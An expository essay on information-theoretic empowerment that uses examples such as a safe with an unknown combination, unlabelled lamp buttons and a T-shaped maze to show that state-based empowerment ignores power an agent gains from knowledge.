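# Knowledge as power: what empowerment measures miss when an agent gains information

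## How empowerment is defined and why it can miss what an agent knows

A man and a woman stand before the same locked door, and only the woman knows the code. Both can press the same keys, and the same sequence would open the door for either of them. She can go in whenever she likes, while he can go in only if he guesses the code. Most people would say that knowing the code gives her a power he lacks.

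Empowerment is a measure of an agent's power based on information theory, the mathematics of communication. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. The measure treats the agent's possible actions as messages and some later outcome as the place where they arrive. Empowerment is the capacity, in bits, of the channel between the two. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in 2005 as a motive for artificial creatures, and AI safety researchers have since used it to score how much influence a machine has, or leaves to its user. But in the form that much of the later work uses, the two people at the door have exactly the same empowerment.

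### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Take a lamp with two buttons, where the left button turns the lamp on and the right button turns it off. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

If someone tosses a fair coin to choose a button, the lamp ends up lit with probability one half, and the entropy of its state is one bit. If she presses the left button three times in four, the entropy falls to about 0.81 bits, because the lamp is now usually lit and its state is easier to predict. If she always presses left, the entropy is zero.

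Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the button, S is the lamp, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the lamp that remains once you know which button she pressed. If the wiring works, H(S | A) is zero, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the lamp, which is one bit if she chooses by tossing a coin, 0.81 bits if she favours the left button, and zero if she always presses the left button. If neither button works, the mutual information is zero whatever she does.

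Those figures depend on her habits as well as on the wiring. Channel capacity takes the habits out:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

The maximum runs over every way of distributing the presses, while the probabilities p(s | a) of each outcome given each button stay fixed. The lamp's capacity is one bit even if its owner never touches it. Suppose that one time in ten, a fault makes the lamp do the opposite of what the button should do. The best distribution of presses then yields only 0.53 bits, because the state of the lamp no longer shows with certainty which button she pressed.

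### Empowerment, and what it was for

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined empowerment as this capacity, with a sequence of n actions as the input and the agent's sensor reading after the last of them as the output:

E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

N-step empowerment is measured over sequences of actions because many differences between situations show up only after several moves. The usual version is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance. A closed-loop version lets later actions depend on what the agent observes along the way, which matters for agents that seek information.

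In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. Each sequence of actions has a single outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information is the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is greatest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, which the agent can always arrange by picking one sequence for each outcome and choosing among those evenly. Klyubin and colleagues worked this out for an agent on an endless square grid that can step in four directions or stay put, and whose sensor reports its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 5 cells after one step and 61 after five. Its five-step empowerment is therefore 5.93 bits. The agent has 3,125 five-step sequences, which would give 11.6 bits if each ended in a different cell, but most of them lead to cells that other sequences also reach.

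*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) informally describes empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of successor states an agent can induce. This number can be fractional because two outcomes count as fewer than two when noise prevents the agent from reliably choosing between them.

The Hertfordshire group wanted a utility function, a score that an agent can try to raise, that would work for any creature in any surroundings. In a companion paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) argued that death provides too little feedback to shape every behaviour directly, and that animals would do better with a more immediate guide. Nearby sugar can guide a bacterium, rank in the group can guide a chimpanzee, and money in the bank can guide a person. Having more of any of these gives the agent more things it could do. Empowerment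 measures this range of options with one formula for all agents, and it implies that an agent without a task should keep its options open. In a maze, for example, the cells with high empowerment were roughly those with a short average path to everywhere else.

### From the sensor to the state of the world

Both 2005 papers define empowerment in terms of what the agent perceives. Klyubin and colleagues explicitly exclude the influence an agent would seem to have from a "god's eye view". A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect of it, directly or indirectly. When they added a pushable box to their grid world and let the agent's sensor report the box's position, five-step empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits. When the sensor did not report the box's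 position, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could push the box just as before.

The figure therefore depends on the outcome variable, which is whatever one chooses as the channel's output. This may be all or part of the world's state, a sensor reading, or the agent's memory; Klyubin and colleagues allowed memory to be included. Much of the later work uses the state. Jung and colleagues define empowerment as a function that assigns a number to each state, with the successor state as the output. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) works mainly with a fully observable world and mentions that the original measure concerned future sensor observations. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe the 2005 definition as one over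 states, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise presents the full-state sensor as the original formulation.

This is a loose account of the history, though a somewhat understandable one. In the empty grid and the maze, only the agent's position could vary, and the sensor reported that position, so the sensor reading and the state were equivalent. They differ once there is a box the agent cannot see.

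Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that a limited sensor matters both after an agent acts, when it observes the results, and before it acts, when it has to work out what situation it is in. The unseen box is an example of the first problem. The person without the code has only the second, since he will see clearly whether the door opens.

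### States, observations and beliefs

The standard model of an agent that acts without seeing everything is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of the world's possible states, the agent's possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the probability of each observation the agent may then receive, and a starting distribution over the states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent can't see the state directly, so it has to choose its actions based on what it has observed and remembers. *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft by Csaky (2026), shows that all the randomness in a finite POMDP over a fixed number of steps can be moved into a hidden starting condition. That condition and the agent's actions then determine everything that happens, and outcomes look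 random to the agent only because it doesn't know the starting condition.

A belief state is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to the possible states of the world, given all it has observed. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state given the old belief and the action, and the factor in front of it weights each state by how likely that state makes the observation.

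Suppose now that the lamp's "on" and "off" buttons have no labels, and that an electrician was equally likely to have connected them either way. The state has two parts, the wiring and whether the lamp is lit. The agent sees only the lamp, so it gives each wiring a probability of one half. It presses the left button and the dark lamp lights up. Under the other wiring the lamp would have stayed dark, so the agent now gives the wiring with "on" at the left a probability of one, though the wiring itself hasn't changed.

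### Physical options and effective options

A physical option is an outcome that some sequence of available actions would produce. An effective option is an outcome the agent can bring about on purpose, given what it knows. Planning researchers have long been concerned with the gap between the two. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, observed that an agent with a plan must check both whether the physical prerequisites hold and whether it has the information to carry the plan out.

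In logical terms, the difference between a physical and an effective option is the order of the quantifiers. With the unlabelled buttons, every wiring has some button that lights the lamp, so a lit lamp is a physical option. But no single button lights the lamp under every wiring, so a lit lamp is not an effective option for an agent that does not know the wiring and has only one press. If the agent has two presses and can see the lamp, it can press the left button and then, if the lamp is still dark, press the right one. What an agent can observe while acting may therefore substitute for what it knows beforehand.

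A graded standard is often more useful than requiring certainty. Attainment is the probability that an agent reaches a given goal if it pursues it. If the goal is to light the lamp with a single press, attainment rises from 1/2 to 1 when the agent learns the wiring. Goal-based measures, including the one that Turner and co-authors call POWER, are based on quantities like this. Epistemic power is the part of an agent's effective options that it has because of what it knows or can observe. The person with the code has more of it than the person beside her.

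### How the agent's ignorance drops out

State-based empowerment is empowerment computed for the true state of the world, whether or not the agent knows that state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, write it for a state r as

E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | r)

This formula takes the state r as given, and the maximisation finds the best distribution of actions for that particular state, as a planner who saw everything could. For the lamp, the result is one bit under either wiring, and so one bit on average. The calculation does not include the agent's belief, so a change in that belief cannot change the result.

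An agent that doesn't know what the buttons do can still follow the best distribution for the lamp, which is an even mix of the two buttons, by pressing them at random. It will produce both outcomes, and an onlooker who knew the wiring could tell from the lamp which button it had pressed. But if the agent wants light, it can't work out which button to press. Capacity requires that different actions have different outcomes. Whoever calculates it must know which action leads to which outcome, but the agent need not. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are clear that the maximising policy in their definition is used to score a state, not to model what the person in that state will do.

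The alternative is to average first and maximise afterwards. Belief-state empowerment is empowerment computed with the effects of each action averaged over the agent's belief state, so that the channel becomes

p(s | a) = Σᵣ p(s | a, r) b(r)

When the outcome variable is the lamp alone, the capacity is zero before the agent has tried a button, because either button leaves the lamp lit with probability one half. After the trial press, the capacity is one bit. State-based empowerment is one bit both before and after the press. If the outcome variable had included the wiring as well as the lamp, the capacity would also have been one bit from the start, because the wiring and the lamp together show which button the agent pressed.

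Salge and colleagues state in their survey that empowerment computed with no information about the present state is at most equal to average empowerment computed with partial information, which is at most equal to average empowerment computed with full information. This is because mixing several channels into one can blur the differences between actions but never sharpen them. In their 2014 paper, they illustrate the extremes with an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid. If the outcome is its absolute position, the agent has two bits of empowerment when it knows its coordinates and none when it has no idea where it is. If the outcome were displacement instead, the lost agent would keep its two bits, because it can still choose which way to move.

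The inventors of empowerment knew of this limitation. In a 2005 footnote, Klyubin and colleagues note that knowing a channel's state may increase its capacity, but they leave out this more general treatment. Salge and colleagues assume in their experiments that the agent knows the exact state of the world. This assumption is harmless for an agent in a maze that always sees its own position, and it makes the computation much easier. The inventors also did not intend empowerment to reward learning. Salge and colleagues describe an agent with high empowerment but little knowledge of its surroundings as being in a perfectly satisfactory position, and they leave curiosity to other measures. Assuming that the agent knows the world's state becomes a problem when someone applies the formula to agents that mainly gain information and interprets the result as their power.

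An agent that estimates its own empowerment, however, has to use its own model of the world, so the estimate changes as it learns. Salge and colleagues note that a region the agent has barely explored can look like a source of noise, and so seem less empowering than it is. But they and others treat the estimate as an approximation of the agent's actual empowerment. On that view, learning the lamp's wiring improves the agent's estimate without changing its empowerment. This oddly implies that the person who learns the door code has corrected an error about how powerful he already was.

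Power also differs from information. Csaky proves that an agent can identify a hidden fact of any size perfectly and have zero empowerment, or have any amount of empowerment and learn nothing about what is hidden. A prisoner who knows the code but cannot reach the keypad is an example of the first case. State-based empowerment sets an upper limit on what knowledge can achieve, because knowledge cannot help an agent bring about an outcome that no action would produce. It does not determine how much the agent can do on purpose within that limit.

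An agent can gain power through information in at least four ways. It can learn an existing fact about the world, such as the combination of a safe. It can obtain a credential, such as a password, that a computer system accepts as permission to act. It can gain ongoing surveillance access to a system, which helps it choose and time actions it could already take. It can also hold a secret, which may be useful only until others learn it.

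## Knowledge: a safe with an unknown combination

A woman wants to open a safe with a four-digit combination. As far as she knows, all 10,000 possible codes are equally likely. She can enter one code or walk away, and if the code is wrong, the keypad shuts down for good. The outcome variable is whether the safe ends up open. Before she decides, a former owner tells her the combination. The safe and the keys she can press haven't changed, but she can now open the safe whenever she likes.

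State-based empowerment is one bit both before and after she hears the combination. Whatever the combination is, one code opens the safe and every other choice leaves it closed, so she can reach two outcomes, and log₂ 2 = 1. Belief-state empowerment, by contrast, rises from almost zero to one bit.

### Empowerment with one attempt

Suppose she has narrowed the combination down to k equally likely candidates. Entering any one of them opens the safe with probability q = 1/k, and walking away leaves it closed. Since the candidates are equally likely to work, they count as a single input. This leaves a channel with two inputs, trying and not trying, and two outputs, open and closed. Engineers call it a Z-channel because a diagram of its three possible routes from input to output looks like a Z.

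If she tries with probability x, the safe opens with probability xq. Let h(p) be the entropy of an event that happens with probability p. The mutual information between her choice and the state of the safe is then

I = h(xq) − x·h(q)

Here h(xq) is the total uncertainty about the safe, and x·h(q) is the part of it that comes from her luck and not from her choice. The mutual information is greatest when xq = 1/(1 + 2^(h(q)/q)), and its value at that point is the capacity:

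C = log₂(1 + q(1 − q)^((1 − q)/q))

With two candidate codes left, the best distribution has her try a code two times in five. The safe then opens one time in five, so the outcome's entropy is 0.72 bits. Luck accounts for 0.4 of those bits, and the remaining 0.32 are her empowerment. The table shows how the figures change as she rules out codes.

| Candidates left | Information gained so far (bits) | Chance of opening the safe | Belief-state empowerment (bits) | State-based empowerment (bits) |
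|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.97 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 1 |
| 2 | 12.29 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.29 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tiny figure in the first row is above zero only because she can walk away. If she had to enter a code, all 10,000 inputs would have the same chance of opening the safe, and the capacity would be zero. The figure also depends on how the outcome is defined. If the outcome included the digits on the keypad's display, she would have more than 13 bits from the start.

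### Bits of information and bits of empowerment

Suppose she learns the combination one digit at a time. Each digit gives her 3.32 bits of information, but the first three together raise her empowerment by only 0.055 bits, while the fourth raises it by 0.945. By the end she has gained 13.29 bits of information but just under one bit of empowerment. Her information grows as she rules out possibilities, but her empowerment depends on how well she controls the outcome, and it can't exceed one bit because the outcome has only two values.

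In their survey, Salge and colleagues define a quantity that connects the two. They look for the coarsest set of distinctions between states that would give an agent as much empowerment as full knowledge of the state. Each combination of the safe requires a different code, so the agent must distinguish all 10,000, which takes 13.29 bits. Facts that don't affect which code works, such as the safe's age or weight, add nothing. Salge and colleagues write in their 2014 paper that an agent can lump together states in which its actions have the same effects without losing empowerment.

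Most of the gain comes at the end, mainly because she has only one attempt. Attainment also rises late, from 0.1 when she knows three digits to 1 when she learns the fourth. The capacity formula makes empowerment rise even more steeply. With two candidates her attainment is one half, but her empowerment is less than a third of a bit, because a closed safe doesn't show whether she walked away or entered the wrong code. When q is small, her empowerment in bits is only about 0.53q.

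### More attempts

A thief who knows three of the four digits in a safe's combination has 0.055 bits of empowerment with one attempt. If the keypad allows ten attempts, however, the thief can try every value of the missing digit and open the safe.

Suppose the keypad allows n attempts, and the safe stays open once opened. An agent who knows nothing about the combination can enter n different codes, and one of them will be right with probability n/10,000. The channel is again a Z-channel, now with q = n/10,000. Her empowerment is 0.055 bits with 1,000 attempts, 0.32 bits with 5,000 and one bit with 10,000. State-based empowerment is one bit at every horizon, so the gap between the two measures shrinks as the horizon grows and disappears at n = 10,000.

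At ten seconds per code, 10,000 attempts take about 28 hours. Over a 28-hour horizon, each measure gives an agent the same empowerment with or without the combination, even though knowing it saves 28 hours of work. For the thief with three digits, the corresponding time is 100 seconds. Belief-state empowerment therefore reflects a piece of knowledge only if the horizon is shorter than the search that the knowledge replaces. If the keypad shuts down after three wrong codes, the search can never finish, and an agent without information stays at 0.00016 bits however long the horizon is.

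Watching the door makes no difference in this version of the safe, but it does if entering another code locks an open safe again. With an open-loop plan, only the last code counts, so her chance stays at 1 in 10,000 however many codes she enters. If she can see the door and stop when it opens, her chance is n/10,000 as before. With 10,000 attempts, her open-loop empowerment is 0.00005 bits and her closed-loop empowerment is one bit. Salge and colleagues guessed in their survey that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios, though they cite an example in which it increases empowerment. The safe that locks again is an extreme exception because the agent has something to find out along the way.

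### Why free information never lowers expected empowerment

The safe is one case of a general result. Suppose an agent is about to make an observation that costs nothing and leaves the world as it is. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, the beliefs it may end up with, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the belief it has now. The same is true of the channels that go with those beliefs. If W is the channel before the observation and Wₒ the channel after the agent observes o, then

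W = Σₒ p(o) Wₒ

The capacity of W is at most the average capacity of the channels Wₒ, because W is a mixture of those channels and capacity is a convex function of the channel.

To prove it, let the agent choose its action A before it looks, so that A is independent of the observation O. An onlooker then sees the outcome S and the observation O and tries to work out what the agent did. The chain rule for mutual information splits what the two together reveal about A in either order:

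I(A; S, O) = I(A; O) + I(A; S | O) = I(A; S) + I(A; O | S)

The term I(A; O) is zero because the action is independent of the observation, and I(A; O | S) cannot be negative, so I(A; S) ≤ I(A; S | O). Someone who sees both the observation and the outcome can tell at least as much about the action as someone who sees only the outcome.

Now let p* be the distribution of actions that achieves the capacity of W, and write I(p*, W) for the mutual information it produces. Then

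C(W) = I(p*, W) ≤ Σₒ p(o) I(p*, Wₒ) ≤ Σₒ p(o) C(Wₒ)

The step from I(p*, W) to the average uses the inequality just proved. The last step holds because replacing p* with the best distribution for each separate channel cannot reduce that channel's mutual information.

This result underlies the inequality in the survey by Salge and colleagues between empowerment with no, partial and full information. They derive the inequality from Jensen's inequality, which states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, and they credit the argument to Capdepuy (2010). In their 2014 paper, Salge and colleagues call empowerment context-free when the agent has no information about the state, and context-dependent when it can tell something about the state. The context-free empowerment in this case is the 0.00005 bits at the start. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective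 behaviours self-organise to criticality*, draw the same distinction and add that an agent needs the context-dependent version to choose actions by their empowerment. They also note that when full information about the world is unavailable, researchers commonly use a context that approximates it. Goal-based measures of power obey a matching inequality.

The result covers only information that the woman can get without using up an action. If she has time for one action and uses it to look for the combination in a desk drawer, the safe will stay closed whatever she finds. The result also assumes that her probabilities are right, and that the horizon and the outcome variable stay the same.

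The two inequalities in the proof correspond to different kinds of gain. In the first, I(p*, W) ≤ Σₒ p(o) I(p*, Wₒ), the agent behaves as before, but the onlooker becomes better at interpreting the outcome. In the last step, the agent adapts its actions to what it has learned. Suppose the woman at the safe knows nothing and spreads her attempts evenly over the codes. Telling the onlooker the combination raises the mutual information from 0.00005 to about 0.0006 bits. Letting her use the combination raises it to one bit, so almost all of the gain comes from her being able to choose differently.

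### News that lowers empowerment

In their 2014 paper, Salge and colleagues write that having sensor information about the starting state "can only increase" empowerment. This is true of the average, which never falls, but a single piece of information can lower empowerment.

A wall switch has a 50% chance of being connected to a lamp that is off. Flipping the switch lights the lamp if they are connected and does nothing otherwise. Someone who doesn't know whether they are connected can leave the switch alone and keep the lamp dark, or flip it and get light with probability one half. This is the same channel as a safe with two candidate combinations, so her belief-state empowerment is 0.32 bits. She then opens the wall and looks at the wires. Her empowerment rises to one bit if the switch is connected and falls to zero if it isn't. The average is 0.5 bits, which is more than 0.32, as the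 theorem requires, even though looking lowers her empowerment half of the time.

It would be odd to call this fall a loss of power, since the switch never worked. Her state-based empowerment was zero all along, and her belief-state empowerment had been too high. Belief-state empowerment therefore depends both on how well an agent knows what to do and on how optimistic it is about what its actions can achieve. Only her knowledge can change the figure for the safe, because every possible state offers the same physical options, whereas with the switch she doesn't know whether the physical option exists.

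Despite the average gain of 0.18 bits, opening the wall leaves her getting what she wants exactly as often, on average, as before. Whether or not she has seen the wires, she will flip the switch if she wants light and leave it alone if she wants darkness. In the first step of the proof, telling the onlooker about the wiring while she still flips the switch two times in five raises the figure from 0.32 to 0.49 bits. In the second, changing her distribution of actions adds only 0.01. A rise in expected belief-state empowerment is therefore not enough to show that an agent has become more able to achieve its goals. It also matters whether the information would ever change what the agent does.

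Low belief-state empowerment also doesn't imply that there is anything to learn. Suppose one woman has ten candidates for a safe's combination, and another knows the combination of a worn safe whose bolt releases at random one time in ten. With one attempt, both have 0.055 bits of belief-state empowerment. Learning the combination would raise the first woman's to one bit, but the second woman already knows hers. To tell the cases apart, one must also calculate state-based empowerment, which is one bit for the good safe and 0.055 for the worn one. If someone discovered why the bolt sticks on some days and not on others, and included the cause in the state, the worn safe would resemble the wall switch. Its state-based empowerment would be one bit on the days when the bolt releases and zero on the others, which is 0.1 on average. The second woman's belief-state empowerment would still be 0.055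 bits until she learned whether the bolt would release that day. *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1980) makes a similar point about planning, that treating an event as random has the same practical effect as treating it as the result of facts that nobody knows.

### Knowing which action to take

Moore's work, a revision of his MIT doctoral thesis, is about the same puzzle, and his main example is also a safe. He credits McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, as the first in artificial intelligence to notice that some actions require knowledge. A program could prove from their axioms that dialling the combination opens the safe, but they saw that a person might not know the combination and so be unable to follow this advice. To solve this, they introduced a term for a person's idea of the combination. Anyone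 can dial his own idea of the combination, and if it is correct, he can open the safe.

Moore objected that the feasibility of an action is not enough for ability. If it were, anyone who can work a dial could open a safe whose combination is 11L-22R-33L, because they can dial that sequence and doing so opens the safe. The same objection applies to state-based empowerment as a measure of what people can do on purpose. It counts the right key presses as an option for the woman at the keypad merely because she can physically make them.

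Planning programs of the time represented an action by listing what must be true before it and what it changes. A programmer could add "knows the combination" to the conditions for opening a safe. But Moore pointed out that telephoning someone would then need a separate condition about knowing the number, and pushing a block somewhere would need one about knowing where the place is. He replaced these conditions with the principle that an agent must know which action to take to achieve a goal by that action. The woman at the safe knows that entering the combination would open it, but not which of her 10,000 possible actions that is.

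To make this precise, Moore used possible worlds. An agent knows something if it is true in every world that the agent's information leaves open. For a simple action, agent a can achieve P by doing what the description ACT describes if

∃x Know(a, x is ACT, and doing x brings about P)

In words, there is a particular action x that the agent knows is the one described and knows would bring about P. The order matters, as it did with the unlabelled buttons, because if "there is" came after "knows", anyone who knew that the safe had a combination would meet the condition.

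*Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, Croft and colleagues, 1985) includes a worked proof that anyone who knows the combination can open the safe. Suppose an agent knows that the combination is C. In every world that the agent's information leaves open, C is the combination, so dialling C is the same action as dialling the combination, and it opens the safe. The agent therefore knows that dialling C opens the safe. The proof relies on the fact that the safe's combination may vary from one world to another, but what it takes to dial C does not. It fails for someone who doesn't know the combination, because the worlds their information leaves open require different codes.

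### Uniform strategies

A strategy is a rule that specifies an agent's action in each state. It is uniform if it specifies the same action in all states that the agent cannot tell apart. "Enter 4071" is a uniform strategy for the woman at the safe. "Enter whatever the combination is" would always work, but it is not uniform, and she can't follow it, because it requires her to enter different codes in states that look identical to her.

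In belief-state empowerment, the channel's inputs are particular codes, and entering 4071 is the same action in every state. If a researcher also allowed "enter the combination" as an input, the averaged channel would have a capacity of one bit even for someone with no idea what the combination was. Calculating state-based empowerment has a similar effect, because the researcher chooses the best distribution of actions separately for each state.

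The phrase "cannot tell apart" suggests that the states fall into separate groups and that the agent always knows which group it is in. This holds in Moore's (1977) earlier version of *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, where the same worlds seem possible from every world in a group, as the axioms listed by the University at Buffalo (2003) imply. The later version drops this. Moore and colleagues point out that someone with a false belief doesn't know the thing he believes, but also doesn't know that he doesn't know it.

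Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, proposes a principle for systems of many agents that depends on the same idea. If a condition is necessary for performing an action, then knowing that the condition holds is also necessary. Suppose a bank forbids its clerks to enter a wrong code. A clerk who obeys may enter 4071 only if it is the combination, and by the principle she must also know that it is. If her information left open a state with a different combination, she would enter 4071 in that state too, because her strategy is uniform, and so break the rule. The woman with one attempt is under no such rule, so she may guess.

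An agent may also follow a plan without knowing all of its steps in advance. In Moore's theory, it need only know what to do first, and know that after each step it will know what to do next. His example is a person who has the combination written on a piece of paper. The person can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling, although at the start he doesn't know the code. The plan is closed-loop, and it is uniform as a rule for turning what he reads into what he dials. If he has time for two actions, his closed-loop empowerment over the safe is one bit even before he reads the paper. His open-loop empowerment is about 0.0001 bits, because the best he can do with a fixed plan is to guess twice.

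### Degrees, skills and reasoning

Moore's condition is all or nothing. Someone with one attempt cannot open the safe in his sense, whether they have two candidate codes or 10,000. Someone who tries every code in turn can open it if the keypad accepts 10,000 attempts, but not if it accepts 9,999. Belief-state empowerment makes finer distinctions. With one attempt, it is 0.32 bits for two candidates and 0.00005 bits for 10,000. With 10,000 candidates, it is 1 bit for 10,000 attempts and 0.999 bits for 9,999. This is a considerable advantage for safes, passwords and other things that people guess. But unlike a capacity in bits, Moore's logic specifies the goal that the agent can achieve and the action that achieves it.

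Moore also excludes some abilities from his account of knowledge. A person may know everything about musical notation and fingering and still be unable to play the piano. Moore treats such a skill as a physical condition for acting, like having a piano. On this view, practice changes which actions are available, so it can raise state-based empowerment, while hearing a combination cannot. The distinction can be hard to draw for an ability like lock picking, which involves both facts about locks and trained fingers. Whoever models the agent has to decide which parts belong to its actions and which to its beliefs.

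Another difficulty is that the logic and belief-state empowerment both idealise the agent's reasoning. Moore and colleagues assume that agents draw every valid conclusion from what they know, which they compare to ignoring friction in physics, and Bayes' rule involves a similar assumption. Suppose the former owner tells the woman only that the combination is the last four digits of 2 to the power of 1,000. Only one code fits, so an ideal reasoner would assign it a probability of one and have a full bit of empowerment at once. But if the woman has no computer and only a minute to spare, she is hardly better off than before.

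## Learning from a cue: belief-state empowerment in a T-shaped maze

The former owner of the safe simply told the woman the combination. An agent that has to find something out for itself usually spends time that it could have used to act. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) describes a T-shaped maze, or T-maze, as a classic setting for studying the choice between seeking information and acting right away. A reward lies in the left or the right arm, but the agent doesn't know which, and it stays in whichever arm it enters. A cue elsewhere in the maze shows where the reward is. An agent that cares only about the reward goes straight to one of the arms and may choose the wrong one, while an agent that values information visits the cue first.

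Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, calculated an agent's empowerment at each stage of such a maze. They hypothesized that exploring increases empowerment, or in their words, that "knowledge is power". Their co-author Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, had written with Salge and colleagues in 2014 that little was known about how learning affects empowerment, beyond a few qualitative observations.

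### The maze and the agent

The agent has three actions: Left, Right and Cue. A coin toss decides which arm holds cheese and which holds an electric shock. An agent that enters an arm gets what is there, and gets it again at the next step regardless of its next action. An agent that goes to the cue sees a sign pointing towards the cheese and can still choose an arm. There are four possible observations: cheese, shock, a sign pointing left and a sign pointing right. The task lasts two steps, so the best plan is to visit the cue and then go to the cheese.

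The agent follows active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience. It models the world as a POMDP and represents its preferences by assigning high probabilities to the observations it wants. It chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, a score that falls when the agent expects to observe what it prefers or to learn something. Wilson and colleagues let it plan only one step ahead, so it can't foresee that the cue will lead it to the cheese. It goes to the cue only because expecting to learn something lowers the score. An agent that planned both steps would go to the cue for the cheese alone.

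### Empowerment at each stage

The outcome variable is the agent's next observation, and the channel averages over the agent's beliefs about the cheese's location, so the result is belief-state empowerment. The table shows what each action leads to when the cheese is on the right.

| | At the start | After seeing the sign | In the right arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | cheese or shock, 1/2 each | shock | cheese |
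| Right | cheese or shock, 1/2 each | cheese | cheese |
| Cue | sign pointing left or right, 1/2 each | sign pointing right | cheese |
| Belief-state empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1.585 | 0 |
| State-based empowerment (bits) | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 |

At the start, Left and Right have the same effects as far as the agent can tell, so they count as one action, as the candidate codes for the safe did.

Suppose the agent in the maze goes to the cue with probability x. Each sign then appears with probability x/2, and cheese and shock each appear with probability (1 − x)/2, so the entropy of the observation is 1 + h(x) bits. For any action, the coin toss leaves one bit of uncertainty about the observation. The mutual information is therefore h(x), which reaches its maximum of one bit when x = 1/2. If the agent chose evenly among its three actions, the mutual information would be 0.92 bits.

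After the agent has seen the sign, each of its three actions leads to a different observation, and it knows which action leads to which observation. Its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, the most that three actions allow. If it enters an arm instead, every later action leads to the same observation, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero.

The sign gives the agent one bit of information, because it settles a question with two equally likely answers. The agent's empowerment rises by 0.585 bits, and its best chance of getting the cheese in a single move rises from 1/2 to 1. Before seeing the sign, it cannot guarantee any of the four observations. Its one bit of empowerment comes from choosing between an arm, which gives cheese or shock, and the cue, which gives one of two signs. After seeing the sign, it can guarantee cheese, shock or another look at the sign.

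Wilson and colleagues don't calculate the state-based figures in the last row, but these figures follow from the maze. When the cheese is in the right arm, Right leads to cheese, Left leads to shock and Cue leads to a sign pointing right, whether or not the agent knows where the cheese is. If the known state includes the location of the cheese, empowerment is log₂ 3 both before and after the agent sees the sign.

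### An unreliable cue

The calculation above can be extended to partial knowledge by letting the cue be wrong some of the time. In the *T-Maze Demo* tutorial for pymdp, a software package that simulates active inference agents, the user can set how often the cue is correct.

Let the cue be correct with probability v. The sign then gives the agent I = 1 − h(v) bits of information about the cheese. The two arms now form a noisy channel, which also has a capacity of I bits. Going back to the cue is a further option, and its outcome cannot be confused with that of entering an arm. Two channels with no inputs or outputs in common have a joint capacity of log₂(2^C₁ + 2^C₂), where C₁ and C₂ are their separate capacities. Here one capacity is I and the other is zero, so

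C = log₂(2^I + 1)

| Cue correct | Information gained (bits) | Attainment of the cheese | Belief-state empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.9 | 1.29 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.585 |

State-based empowerment is 1.585 bits in every row. With the safe, almost all of the gain in empowerment came with the last digit. In the maze, a cue that gives about half the information also produces about half the gain.

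### Information that comes too late

Wilson and colleagues also calculate how much the agent can expect to learn from each of its first actions. They get one bit for Cue and zero for Left and Right. The zeros depend on how they set up the agent's model. In that model, both arms lead to a single hidden state where cheese and shock are equally likely, so the agent has nothing to find out about that state.

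If the hidden state instead records where the cheese is, an agent that enters the right arm and gets a shock learns that the cheese is on the left. It gains one bit, as much as it would have gained from the cue, but it can't leave the arm, so its empowerment is zero. Exploring can therefore reduce empowerment. This is consistent with the rule that free information never lowers expected empowerment, because getting this information took away the agent's freedom to move.

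Csaky showed that an agent with zero empowerment can still identify a hidden fact perfectly. Wilson and colleagues' further claim, that an agent needs empowerment to gain any information, is true of an agent that has to walk to the cue but not of all agents.

### Objective, subjective and true empowerment

Wilson and colleagues distinguish several kinds of empowerment. Objective empowerment uses the true probability of each observation given each action, and measures the control an agent could have in principle. Subjective empowerment uses the agent's own beliefs about those probabilities, and measures the control the agent believes it has. It corresponds to belief-state empowerment with observations as the outcome variable. True empowerment, which is close to the idea of effective options, is what the agent can actually do. They say that this is what one would ideally measure, but admit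 that they have no procedure for calculating it, so they use the kinds they can compute.

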